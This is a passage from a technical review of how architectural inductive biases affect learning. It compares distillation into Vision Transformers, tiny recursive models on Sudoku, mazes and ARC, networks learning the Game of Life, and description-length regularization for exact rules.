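The shuffled version rearranged the teacher's grid in one fixed random order. The features and module were the same, but about four fifths of the improvement disappeared. Choi and colleagues conclude that the useful part of the teacher's knowledge is where its features are located. The shuffled task may also be harder, because at each patch the student has to predict the CNN's features for another part of the image. The experiment can't fully separate the lost spatial information from this added difficulty, but either way the ViT benefits from features that line up with its own patches.

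The students could also surpass their teachers by a wide margin, which they could not have done by merely copying the teachers' decisions. On a set of bird photographs, the CNN scored only 36.4%, partly because it was given 32×32 versions of the pictures, but using it as a teacher raised the ViT's score from 17.7% to 48.4%. On images of colon tissue, the ViT already scored higher than its teacher, at 82.0% against 77.2%. Training with the CNN's features raised the ViT's score to 86.4%, while matching only the CNN's outputs lowered it to 74.1%.

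The benefit was greatest for students with the least built-in locality and the fewest training images. On CIFAR-100, the plain ViT gained 17.3 points, while CvT, a Transformer with built-in convolutions, gained 3.0. With a fifth of the training images, the plain ViT's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 67.6%. Choi and colleagues also tested for the bias more directly by shifting the input images. The distilled students' features stayed almost as stable as a CNN's, which suggests that the students had learned some of the CNN's response to shifts as well as its accuracy.

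## Sudoku, mazes and ARC: puzzles on grids

Grid puzzles are a strict test of how well an architecture fits a task, because a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Researchers who train small networks on them mostly use Sudoku, mazes and a collection called ARC, and the cells relate to one another differently in each.

A Sudoku has 81 cells, some of them already filled, and no digit may repeat in any row, column or 3×3 box. Each cell therefore constrains 20 others: eight in its row, eight in its column and the four remaining cells of its box. These 20 depend only on the cell's position, so they are the same in every puzzle. Researchers usually train models on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, and test them on about 423,000.

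The mazes in Maze-Hard are 30×30 grids of walls and free cells, and the network has to mark a shortest path from start to goal. Each step goes to a neighbouring cell, and the same moves are allowed everywhere. But every path is longer than 110 steps, and a wall at the far end of the maze can determine whether a cell near the start belongs to the path.

In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, the rule changes from one task to the next. Each task has two to four example pairs of coloured grids, up to 30×30, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might reflect a shape or make coloured blocks fall as if by gravity. Solvers usually get two guesses. The original is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

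### A small network applied to its own answer

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which improves its answer by applying one two-layer network over and over. It simplified the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a slightly earlier design with two networks and 27 million weights. TRM keeps three lists of numbers for each cell: x for the puzzle, y for the current answer and z for scratch work. One cycle consists of

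z ← net(x + y + z), six times,
y ← net(y + z), once.

Only the first update includes x, which lets one network do both jobs. A round has three cycles, or 2 · 7 · 3 = 42 layers, and the model runs up to 16 rounds, each starting from the previous round's y and z. During training, the loss compares the answer with the correct solution after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it starts from. Sixteen rounds apply 672 layers, although the model stores the weights of only two.

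Repeated passes are essential. An ordinary network with 27 million weights that answered in one pass solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared several designs on Sudoku-Extreme. A one-pass Transformer got more than 30 cells wrong per puzzle, while HRM and two simpler looped Transformers steadily corrected their answers over 16 rounds. On mazes, HRM found most of the path in its first update.

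TRM comes in two versions, which differ in how the cells exchange information. One uses attention, with rotary codes for each cell's place in the grid read row by row. The other uses an MLP across the positions. Simplified to a single layer, the MLP computes

output_i = Σ_j M_ij h_j,

where h_j is the list of numbers at cell j and M is a learned table with one entry for every pair of cells. Attention recomputes its weights from the contents of the cells, while M is the same for every puzzle once training ends. M has 81² = 6,561 entries for a Sudoku and 900² = 810,000 for a maze. The complete MLP version has 5 million weights for Sudoku and 19 million for 30×30 grids, compared with 7 million for the attention version.

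### Opposite results on Sudoku and mazes

Jolicoeur-Martineau found that the MLP version did better on Sudoku and the attention version on everything else. Wang and Reid repeated the comparison in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (February 2026) and added two networks that put Mamba-2, a linear recurrent design, in front of the attention or the MLP.

| Network | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
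|---|---|---|
| Attention, 2025 | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| MLP, 2025 | 87.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention, 2026 | 72.2% | 60.8% |
| MLP, 2026 | 87.4% | 0.0% |
| Mamba-2 and attention | 66.5% | 80.6% |
| Mamba-2 and MLP | 84.2% | 0.0% |

The two hybrids are the most useful addition because they show the same reversal in networks that Jolicoeur-Martineau did not train. The lower maze score for attention is weaker evidence, since maze accuracy varied between 6% and 85% from one saved version of a network to the next.

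Other reruns also favor the MLP version over the attention version on Sudoku. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.6% on Sudoku and 79.0% on mazes with the attention version. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports 88.3% on Sudoku with the MLP version after adjusting its training. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) tested publicly released networks on 1,000 hard Sudokus, and the MLP solved 74.4% while two attention networks solved 59.2% and 53.1%.

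The MLP may have learned something about mazes despite scoring 0.0%, because a maze counts as solved only if all 900 cells are right. A network that gets each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will solve 44% of Sudokus but only about one maze in 8,500. The gap in scores between the two puzzles therefore exaggerates the difference in accuracy per cell.

### Explaining the reversal

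A fixed table suits Sudoku very well. Describe each filled cell j by nine numbers x_j, with a 1 for its digit and 0 for the others, and each empty cell by nine zeros. Let M_ij be 1 if cells i and j constrain each other and 0 if they don't. Then

c_i = Σ_j M_ij x_j

counts how often each digit occurs among the 20 cells related to cell i. If only one digit has a count of zero, it must go in cell i. The same table works for all nine digits and for every puzzle. Very hard Sudokus need much more than this step, but they still depend on the same 20 relations.

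The attention version has to produce this pattern from its scores, which is awkward when the grid is read row by row. The first two cells of the top row constrain each other, but the last cell of the top row and the first cell of the second row do not, even though both pairs are adjacent in the sequence. The network can distinguish the pairs only after earlier layers have computed each cell's position in the grid.

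In a maze, relative position is much more informative. Except at the edges, a cell's neighbours are always 1 or 30 places away. The same rule can also apply to every cell. For example, you can solve a maze without loops by repeatedly turning dead ends into walls. A dead end is any free cell with three walls around it, other than the start or the goal. When no dead ends remain, the remaining free cells form the path. Attention shares its weights across cells and can learn this rule once, while the MLP would have to learn it separately for each of the 900 cells.

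This explanation fits the scores, but the experiments don't isolate it. Jolicoeur-Martineau says only that the difference is "probably" due to inductive biases and to the MLP's excess capacity on large grids. The amount of training data also differed, because each of the 1,000 Sudokus came with 1,000 shuffled variants and each of the 1,000 mazes with only eight rotations and reflections. The MLP therefore had less than a hundredth as many training grids for mazes as for Sudoku, even though it had almost four times as many weights. On ARC-AGI-1, which also has grids of up to 30×30 but came with 1,000 variants per example, the MLP scored 29.6% and attention 44.6%, so large grids alone evidently don't reduce an MLP's score to zero.

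Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on simpler tasks in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. In one task, each of 16 output bits is the parity of three particular bits from a random 16-bit input. As in Sudoku, the relevant inputs depend only on position. A Transformer made no progress for long stretches, then improved abruptly whenever its attention heads found the right inputs for another output. When the researchers added the correct pattern to its attention scores, it learned the task almost immediately, so finding the pattern was the hard part. An MLP-Mixer, the design that inspired TRM's MLP version, was about ten times better at learning the pattern. It had no such advantage on cellular automata, where one rule about neighbouring cells applies everywhere, as in a maze. These results support the explanation, though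 neither network was recursive.

Evidence from inside trained models is weaker. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, disturbed the numbers at one cell of a trained TRM and measured how much of the change stayed nearby. When they disturbed the answer state on mazes, 58% of the change stayed within one step along the path, compared with 2.6% by chance. On Sudoku, 19% stayed within the same 3×3 box, compared with 11% by chance. The lower Sudoku figure is expected, since 12 of the 20 cells that constrain a given cell lie outside its box. Disturbing the scratch state on mazes had no clearly local effect. The study also covers only networks that are already trained, so it doesn't show which architecture learns this behavior more easily.

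A direct test would rearrange the cells of every maze in the same random order. The MLP should do no worse, as with shuffled pixels, while attention should lose its advantage if that advantage comes from relative position. A matching test for Sudoku would give attention a list of the 20 cells related to each cell. The TRM experiments instead compare different puzzles, which also differ in grid size and amount of training data.

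### Attention models that solve Sudoku

Later attention models have passed the MLP's 87.4%. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, September 2026) reported 98.41% on Sudoku-Extreme and 84.70% on mazes with a looped attention model of 13.6 million weights. The team tested it on six kinds of task, including the Game of Life, and focused on making training stable. Their method limits how far one update can move the scratch state, and a learned gate sets how much of that update to apply. They also add a little noise, use large batches and send gradients back through only the last few updates.

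The gate and the other additions tested one by one explain little of the Sudoku score, since the model averaged 97.29% over three runs without them. Most of the difference from TRM must therefore come from what that simpler version already had, including twice as many layers, larger batches and different training data.

The training data may matter most. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained on 1,000 puzzles and their shuffled variants, whereas Shakhvalieva and colleagues used the full training split of Sudoku-Extreme, without variants. They don't give its size, but they contrast it with "a smaller underlying puzzle set". Their result shows that attention can learn Sudoku very well, but not that it can do so from 1,000 puzzles, the setting where the MLP won.

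Their own baseline doesn't settle this either. They report 87.4% for TRM, exactly the published score of the MLP version, but list the model at 7 million weights, the size of the attention version. If the baseline was an attention model trained on the full split, better data alone added about 13 points. If it was the MLP version, or if they reused the published figure, the score doesn't show how much attention gains from the data.

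Two other models provide a fairer comparison because they learned from the same 1,000 puzzles as TRM. Movahedi and colleagues' FPRM reached 94.2% with attention and 7 million weights. It rescales the numbers passing through the loop so that they stay bounded over many repetitions, and it stops when its internal state has almost stopped changing. FPRM can need a lot of computation. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested the released version on a sample of puzzles, where it reached 90.1% after 3,744 layers, more than five times as many as TRM normally uses.

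Li, Muhtar and colleagues' model, InfiLoop, reached 97.9%. They had found that 20.9% of the correct cells in the attention version of TRM became wrong at least once over 36 later updates. InfiLoop reduced this to 2.4% by carrying forward a weighted average of its earlier states instead of only the latest one. The attention version's errors on Sudoku therefore came partly from how the loop passed on its results. This can't explain the whole gap between the attention and MLP versions of TRM, because both use the same loop.

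InfiLoop combines attention with a 3×3 convolution, and the paper doesn't report results without the convolution, so the effect of attention alone is unclear. The 97.9% also seems inconsistent with the paper's study of longer loops, where accuracy on a sample of the test puzzles peaked at 92.7%. Even 92.7% is above the MLP's 87.4%.

So the claim that attention suits Sudoku badly is too strong. With TRM's original training method and 1,000 puzzles, the MLP beat attention by about 13 to 15 points, but changing the loop was enough for attention to overtake it. The MLP also improved when Glass and colleagues replaced TRM's separate answer and scratch states with a single state, part of which changes slowly. Their MLP result rose by 3.8 points to about 92%. They still use an MLP for Sudoku and attention for the other puzzles.

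### Treating ARC as images

An ARC rule can depend on shapes, distances or symmetry, so no fixed pattern of connections suits every task. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) instead builds general assumptions about pictures into its model, VARC. VARC is a Vision Transformer with 18 million weights, trained only on ARC data. It places each puzzle grid on a larger 64×64-pixel canvas and reads the canvas in 2×2 patches.

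For each new task, the model trains for about 70 seconds on one GPU, using the two to four solved examples and rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of them. It then answers the test question from 510 views that differ in position and scale, and submits the two most common answers. Hu and colleagues added the spatial assumptions one after another and measured accuracy on ARC-AGI-1.

| Version, each building on the row above | Accuracy |
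|---|---|
| One token per cell, one-dimensional positions | 26.8% |
| Two-dimensional relative positions | 43.0% |
| 2×2 patches | 45.4% |
| Random placement on the canvas | 48.3% |
| Random enlargement of the grid | 54.5% |

Two-dimensional positions seem to matter most, with a gain of 16.2 points, but that step also replaced absolute positions with relative ones. When Hu and colleagues changed only the finished model's rotary position encoding from two dimensions to one, accuracy fell by just 3.5 points, to 51.0%. The other assumptions apparently made up for much of the missing information, so the gains in the table depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts.

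Patches added 2.4 points. A patch can contain several colours, so the network's input has many different local patterns instead of ten kinds of cell. Random placement, which teaches the network that a rule works anywhere on the canvas, added 2.9 points. Random enlargement, which turns each cell into a block of identical pixels, added 6.2 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that enlargement helps so much because a Vision Transformer has almost no built-in assumption about scale, while its patches already share weights across positions. Both augmentations change the training data, so the network still has to learn the invariance.

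Stronger built-in locality didn't help further. Hu and colleagues also trained U-Nets, a type of CNN that outputs an image. At about 17 million weights, the U-Net scored 47.5% and the Vision Transformer 54.5%, and the U-Nets also scored lower at the smaller and larger sizes. Many ARC rules copy a colour from a distant part of the grid, and the Transformer's attention maps showed cells attending to the exact cell they had to copy.

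Spatial assumptions explain only part of VARC's score. The finished model got 35.9% with one view and one guess. Voting over many views raised this to 49.8%, a larger gain than either patches or augmentation produced, and allowing a second guess added the rest of the final score.

### Spatial bias in later ARC systems

Several small models from 2026 also learn only from ARC-type puzzles, and they differ in how much spatial structure they build in.

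| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Built-in spatial structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with attention (2025) | 44.6% | 7.8% | order of cells only |
| VARC (2025) | 54.5% | 8.3% | 2D positions and patches |
| FPRM (June 2026) | 47.5% | 6.2% | order of cells only |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues (September 2026) | 59.5% | 11.7% | convolution |
| InfiLoop (October 2026) | 49.1% | 13.6% | 3×3 convolution |
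| Glass and colleagues (November 2026) | 50.0% | 8.3% | order of cells only |

The two models with convolution have the highest scores on ARC-AGI-2. Shakhvalieva and colleagues used convolution for ARC but not for the other puzzles, which suggests that they found it useful there. But the models also differ in size and training, and neither paper reports an ARC score without the convolution. The public test set of ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 tasks, so the gap between 11.7% and 13.6% is about two tasks.

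Results for the same design can also vary widely between studies. The Universal Reasoning Model, a looped Transformer with convolution, has a published score of at least 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, but Shakhvalieva and colleagues measured 7.5% with a version half the size.

Large language models scored higher without any built-in two-dimensional structure. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, a system built on the language model Grok 4 reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while a combination of VARC models reached 60.4% and 11.1%. Systems built on language models generally read a grid as a string of text symbols, although some of the underlying models may also have learned from images. With enough pretraining, a model can therefore do without the spatial assumptions that help a network of 18 million weights. The scores are from 2025 and understate what the best systems could do by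 late 2026.

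## Why networks with the right structure still miss the exact rule

CNNs often fail to learn the rule of Conway's Game of Life, even though the task suits them about as well as any could. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and its neighbours are the eight cells around it. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A cell's next state depends only on the 3×3 block centred on it, and the rule is the same everywhere, so the CNN's assumptions of locality and weight sharing both hold exactly.

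### Twenty-five weights that compute the Game of Life

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, give a CNN with 25 weights that computes one step exactly. It uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Let n be the number of live neighbours, and let c be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if it is dead. Two 3×3 filters compute

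a = ReLU(n + c/10 − 3)
b = ReLU(n + c − 2)

and the next layer combines them into ReLU(b − 10a). The value b is positive when there are enough live cells, and a cancels it when there are too many. A dead cell with three live neighbours has a = 0 and b = 1, so the result is 1. A live cell with three has a = 0.1 and b = 2, and the result is again 1. With four or more live neighbours, 10a is always larger than b, so the result is 0. A last unit pushes the output close to 0 or 1, which helps in training but adds nothing to the logic.

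Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks with this layout from random weights, each on a million random 32×32 boards, and only three learned the rule. With three times as many filters in each layer, which makes 85 weights, more than half succeeded. To reach the same success rate when predicting two steps ahead, networks needed four times the minimum number of filters. For three to five steps, even 24 times the minimum was not enough.

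### Lucky starting weights

Their explanation draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. The hypothesis is that a large random network contains many small subnetworks, or tickets, a few of which happen to start close to a good solution, and that training succeeds mainly because those few converge quickly. The 25-weight network has only one ticket. The network with three times the filters has six filters in its first layer and three units in its second, so it contains 15 · 3 = 45 combinations of two filters and one unit with the minimal layout. If each had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Their chances are not independent, because they share filters, but the number of tickets still grows quickly with width.

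*Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2020) went much further in this direction. A cellular automaton is any rule that, like Life, updates every cell based on its neighbourhood. Gilpin's networks had 12 layers of 100 units, or about 112,000 weights, and learned all the randomly chosen automata in the study. In narrow networks, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, and some of these networks never learned the whole rule.

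Springer and Kenyon also tested how much the starting weights matter. They took starting weights from which the minimal network had learned Life, flipped the signs of a few at random and trained again. One flip made training fail about 20% of the time, and the success rate fell below half only after four to six flips. A rate near half is still about ten times the rate for fresh random weights, so the good starting points must fill a fairly large region. More surprisingly, when they flipped one sign in a network that had already learned the rule, training failed to recover the rule about 90% of the time, although every other weight was still correct.

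The training boards mattered too. In the main experiment, the share of live cells varied evenly from 0 to 100% between boards. About 86% of cells on such boards are dead one step later, so a network that always predicts death is right most of the time, and some of the networks ended up doing exactly that. If every board has the same share d of live cells, the chance that a cell is alive one step later is

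56d³(1 − d)⁵ + 28d³(1 − d)⁶.

The first term covers cells with three live neighbours and the second covers live cells with two. The total is highest when d is about 0.36. Springer and Kenyon found that the minimal network did best at a density of 0.35, where 14% of runs succeeded. That was roughly twice the rate at 0.40 and three times the rate at 0.30. They suggest that boards at this density contain the most examples of births and survivals. But the formula gives 0.34, 0.37 and 0.36 at densities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Such small differences can hardly explain a threefold change in success.

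### A function that rises and falls

*It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026) keeps the same wiring but replaces ReLU with other activation functions, the non-linear functions a network applies between layers. It counts a run as successful if the network reaches perfect accuracy on a separate set of 304 boards.

| Activation function | Can it both rise and fall? | Successful runs |
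|---|---|---|
| Quadratic with learned coefficients | yes | 128 of 128 |
| PReLU: negative inputs times a learned slope | yes, if the slope turns negative | 124 of 128 |
| Square, x² | yes | 15 of 16 |
| SiLU, x · σ(x) | yes, slightly | 15 of 16 |
| Absolute value | yes | 8 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU: negative inputs times a small fixed slope | no | 4 of 16 |
| CELU, a ReLU with a curved negative part | no | 1 of 16 |
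| ReLU, tanh and σ | no | 0 of 16 each |

The learned quadratic adds nine adjustable numbers to the network, but they can't be the main reason it succeeded, because plain squaring adds none and failed only once.

The Game of Life suits an activation function that can both rise and fall, because a cell lives only when its count of live neighbours is neither too low nor too high. Let s = n + c/2, where n is that count and c is 1 if the cell is alive now and 0 if it is dead. The cell is alive at the next step exactly when s is 2.5, 3 or 3.5. This means (s − 3)² is at most 0.25 if the cell will be alive and at least 1 if it will be dead, so one filter followed by a square can separate the two cases. A monotonic function, which never falls, can't do this with one filter because its value at s = 8 is at least as high as its value at s = 3, so it needs a second filter to cancel the first.

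With a square activation, the wiring is therefore no longer minimal, because either of the two filters is enough on its own. Ahmed and Davis present their result as an alternative to relying on scale and lucky initial weights, but it is partly compatible with the lottery ticket account, since a better activation function also gives a network of the same size more ways to succeed.

An activation function's ability to decrease can't be the whole explanation either. PReLU became non-monotonic in only some runs, yet nearly all PReLU runs succeeded. When Ahmed and Davis fixed its slope for negative inputs at 0.25, which makes it monotonic, 59% of runs still succeeded. The success rate was 25% for leaky ReLU, whose slope there is usually 0.01, and zero for ReLU, whose slope there is zero. Stuck units probably explain this trend. If a ReLU unit's input is negative for every example, its gradient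 is zero and training can't change it. The minimal network has only one unit in its second layer, and when that unit is stuck, no gradient reaches the filters below it.

The zero for tanh depends on the training setup. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, trained a similar network with 23 weights and tanh after its first layer, and 89 of 100 runs learned Life. With ReLU, 24 did. Tanh is monotonic, but the network can use its two filters to subtract one shifted tanh curve from another, which gives a hump. Bibin and Dereventsov used ReLU in the second layer and boards with 38% live cells instead of 50%. They also picked the best step size for each setting, and the one for tanh was 30 times larger than the one Ahmed and Davis used for everything. So the table ranks activation functions under one training setup, and tuning might change the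 order. The ReLU result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because at Springer and Kenyon's success rate of 4.7%, a batch of 16 runs would all fail 46% of the time.

The quadratic networks were less sensitive to the density of live cells. Ahmed and Davis tried densities from 0.05 to 0.95, with 16 runs at each. At most densities all 16 quadratic networks succeeded, and the lowest counts below 0.95 were 12 at a density of 0.90 and 13 at 0.30. ReLU networks with twice the minimum number of filters succeeded in at most five of 16 runs, at densities of 0.40 and 0.60. At 0.95 every network failed. By the formula above, only about one live cell remains per 63 boards after a step at that density, so the networks had almost no examples of live cells to learn from.

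Bibin and Dereventsov's networks also had to predict two steps at once, where the choice of examples mattered more. They designed a single 64×64 board, filled it with informative patterns and mirrored it so that each pattern appeared in several orientations. With tanh and the Adam optimizer, training on this board instead of a stream of random ones had the following effect:

| Network for two steps | Random boards | One designed board |
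|---|---|---|
| The same 23 weights applied twice | 44% | 81% |
| Separate weights for each step | 15% | 68% |

The rows also show that sharing weights across steps helps when the rule is the same at every step. None of the minimal networks learned to predict three steps.

### Many steps of Life

Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested recursive models on a longer version of the task. Each example gives a starting board of up to 17×17 cells and a number of steps, up to 50. The model has to produce the board after that many steps, with every cell correct.

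| Model | Convolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model without recursion | no | 8.17% |
| TRM | no | 7.11% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | yes | 55.42% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | no | 66.08% |

The 48-point gap between TRM and the Universal Reasoning Model suggests that convolution helps a lot, as expected for a local rule. In the versions tested, the two models have the same number of layers and repetitions and about the same number of weights. But the Universal Reasoning Model also sends gradients back through the loop differently, and each model was trained with its own recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convolution.

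The last row shows that convolution isn't necessary for a good score, because attention can learn which cells are neighbours. Convolution may still help, since the model in that row also has twice as many layers and trains on batches of 8,192 examples instead of 768. Batch size alone can make a large difference. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues built up each batch of 8,192 from four smaller ones, accuracy on new boards and longer runs fell from 63.16% to 37.71%, a drop more than twice the gap between their model and the Universal Reasoning Model.

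These models also read the board row by row as one sequence. A short convolution along that sequence connects a cell to its left and right neighbours but not to the ones above and below. The results are therefore weak evidence about two-dimensional convolutions, which would match the rule of Life much better. A score of 66% is also far below that of the exact rule, which would get every board right.

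### When other weights have a lower loss

In the Game of Life, the exact weights bring the loss almost to zero, but they are hard to reach through training. On other tasks, some wrong weights have a lower loss than the exact ones, so better optimization would move the network away from the right rule.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, show that networks with the right structure can still miss the exact rule for the language aⁿbⁿ, in which each string is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. The network reads a string and predicts each next symbol. They set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that one cell goes up by 1 at each *a* and down by 1 at each *b*. For strings of any length, the cell returns to zero when the string should end.

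They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the methods for preventing overfitting. The network with the lowest validation loss had trained on strings with up to 21 *a*'s. It was correct on strings with up to 72, but from 73 on, its count was slightly off and it accepted strings that were one *b* short. On a test that went up to 1,500 *a*'s, it predicted 77.3% of the predictable symbols correctly.

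Wrong weights can have a lower loss partly because the training strings are a random sample. In this language, after each *a* there is a 30% chance that the *b*'s begin. Suppose ten training strings reach a certain number of *a*'s and by chance only one stops there. The exact network predicts 30% and has a loss of −ln 0.3 − 9 ln 0.7 = 4.41 on those ten predictions. A network that has memorized the sample's frequency predicts 10% and has a loss of 3.25. Lowering the loss below the exact network's therefore means learning the sample's chance frequencies, which differ from one length to the next.

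Regularization is supposed to prevent this by penalizing complexity. The L1 penalty is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty uses their squares instead. Lan and colleagues searched near the exact network and near the best trained one, and recorded the lowest loss they found around each.

| Penalty added to the prediction loss | Near the exact network | Near the best trained network |
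|---|---|---|
| None | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| L2, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Without a penalty, the trained and exact networks are practically tied. Another network, trained without early stopping, reached 0.357 with an accuracy of only 65%. L1 and L2 strongly favour the trained network because the exact one contains many weights of 127, which hold its gates fully open or shut. Part of this gap comes from how Lan and colleagues built the exact network, whose large LSTM cell weights add up to 19 · 127 = 2,413. Replacing each 127 with 20 would reduce that sum to 380 and keep the gates within a few billionths of fully open or shut. But 380 is more than twice the total of about 163 near the trained network, so L1 would still favour the wrong weights.

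Description length measures complexity as the number of bits needed to write down the network, plus the number needed to write down the data with the network's help. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so a simple number takes few bits even if it is large. The weight 127 takes about 19 bits, while 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes about 57. L1 would penalize 127 over 5,000 times as much as 0.02234. Under description length, the exact network had the lowest loss in the area they explored.

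The comparison with the trained network is weaker evidence than it seems. Gradient descent almost never lands on simple fractions, so this measure penalizes any network trained that way, even one that follows the right rule. The number of bits also changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) got a stronger result in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* by using description length as the training objective and searching for networks by evolution. They found small networks for aⁿbⁿ, several related languages and binary addition, and proved that networks they found were correct for every possible input.

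Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six languages, including nested brackets and a tiny fragment of English. They put an exact network into the starting population and let evolution modify it under each objective. For the English fragment, the results were:

| Penalty | Training loss, compared with the best possible rule | Test loss, compared with the best possible rule |
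|---|---|---|
| None, but with a limit on size | 4.0% lower | 39.4% higher |
| L2 | 1.3% lower | 21.0% higher |
| L1 | 1.0% lower | 12.6% higher |
| Description length | about the same | 2.0% higher |

No objective preserved the exact network here. Minimizing description length replaced it with a network less than half as long that gave some possible symbols a probability of zero. It also replaced the exact network for nested brackets of two kinds. The new network was 252 bits shorter and needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so its total description length was lower, even though its test loss was 2% above the optimum. Abudy and colleagues conclude that description length selects perfect solutions over approximations, but these two cases show that it can also favor a shorter approximation when the training data contain too little evidence against it. For the simpler languages,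 minimizing description length kept the exact networks or equally good ones.

They also ran ordinary gradient descent from exact weights on three of the languages. The test loss rose every time, by only 0.1 to 0.2% of the optimum without a penalty, and by as much as 5% with L1 or L2. Training therefore moved the networks away from the exact rule, and these penalties increased the drift.

Researchers have not yet shown that description length helps large networks in practice. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some description-length objectives for Transformers would compress any dataset as well as possible, up to a constant, as the available resources grow, but warns that they may be hard to optimize.

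### Rules that agree on every example

As with the sixteen objects, the training data can't separate rules that agree on every example. Gilpin makes this point about cellular automata. A 3×3 block of live and dead cells has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and an arbitrary automaton can assign any outcome to a pattern missing from the training data. Life's rule depends only on the cell's own state and the number of live neighbours, so a learner that assumes this has just 18 cases to learn. A convolution does not build in that assumption, because the nine weights of its filter can all be different.

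Even 18 cases may not all appear in the training data. On random boards with 5% live cells, only about one cell in 2,700 has four or more live neighbours. A network that learned nothing about overcrowding would still be right for 99.96% of cells. Only about one cell in 26 billion has eight live neighbours, so the network's output for that case depends almost entirely on its inductive bias.

Sequence length causes the same problem. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* proves that a network can fit all the training lengths and still fail beyond them if its answer can depend on a position, or on an internal state that drifts as the input gets longer. One of the paper's Transformers reversed strings of length 40 without an error but was at chance by length 50. With the paper's proposed design, accuracy stayed at 96.9% or above at every length up to 500 in 27 of the 30 runs that fitted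 the training lengths. The paper's Transformers failed to generalize to longer strings on the even pairs task, whereas Butoi and colleagues' Transformers succeeded, so the outcome also depends on the exact task and training method.

More data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity, but information about longer inputs can. Teney and colleagues supplied some of this information through the architecture. In their copying task, they trained the weights on sequences of at most 10 symbols but tuned the activation functions on sequences of up to 15. They then froze those functions and trained a new network with them. This network was more accurate on the longer test sequences than an ordinary Transformer with the same ALiBi position encoding, but it still did not solve the task.

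Rare cases in the training data can constrain the learned rule almost as little as missing cases do. For example, Transformers make flip-flop errors at unusual gaps and can still have a very low average loss. The remainder task with unseen moduli is closer to Gilpin's case, because the training data contains no examples with those moduli.

### A bias tuned to one task

A designer who knows the task can add the missing bias by hand, as with the square for Life, but that bias may be wrong for another task. For example, a square rises and falls only once, so it would be a poor match for an automaton in which a cell lives when its number of live neighbours is odd.

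Teney and colleagues' task-specific Transformers are an example of this trade-off. In these Transformers, tuned curves made of short straight segments replace both the usual activation function, GeLU (a smoothed ReLU), and the exponential inside softmax. Eight networks with different random weights trained together and shared the same curves, which were tuned on held-out data. Both measures were meant to stop the curves from fitting the quirks of one network.

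Few benefits carried over to other algorithmic tasks, and those that did were mainly between similar tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal order and in reverse. Teney and colleagues compared accuracy after a fixed number of training steps, so where the curves did worse than the standard design, some of the gap may reflect slower learning rather than lower final accuracy.

The tuned curves helped less with language than with arithmetic. On simple children's stories, they raised the accuracy of predicting the next token by less than one percentage point in most cases and by 2.4 points at best. The gains were larger for computer code than for ordinary text. Curves tuned on one language or code dataset also worked reasonably well on the others. When Teney and colleagues started from softmax and let training adjust it, it barely changed. Among designs of this type, standard Transformers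 therefore seem much closer to the best one for language than for arithmetic.

*Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, a November 2026 follow-up from the same group, tested this with more than 6,000 language models of 40 to 120 million weights. Only the 128 numbers that define the curves carried over from one model to the next. Curves tuned on mathematics questions made models worse than the standard design on text and code. Curves tuned on text made models better than the standard design on text and code, and about as good on mathematics. This difference may arise because ordinary text is more varied than the mathematics questions, which follow 56 fixed types.

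Even within mathematics, most curves tuned on one type of question did not help with the other types. A model that learned all types at once gained 1.3 points from tuned curves, while models that learned a single type gained 3.5 to 7.5. Curves tuned on text with its tokens in scrambled order worked very badly, so the useful curves must reflect the structure of the data and not just how often each token occurs.

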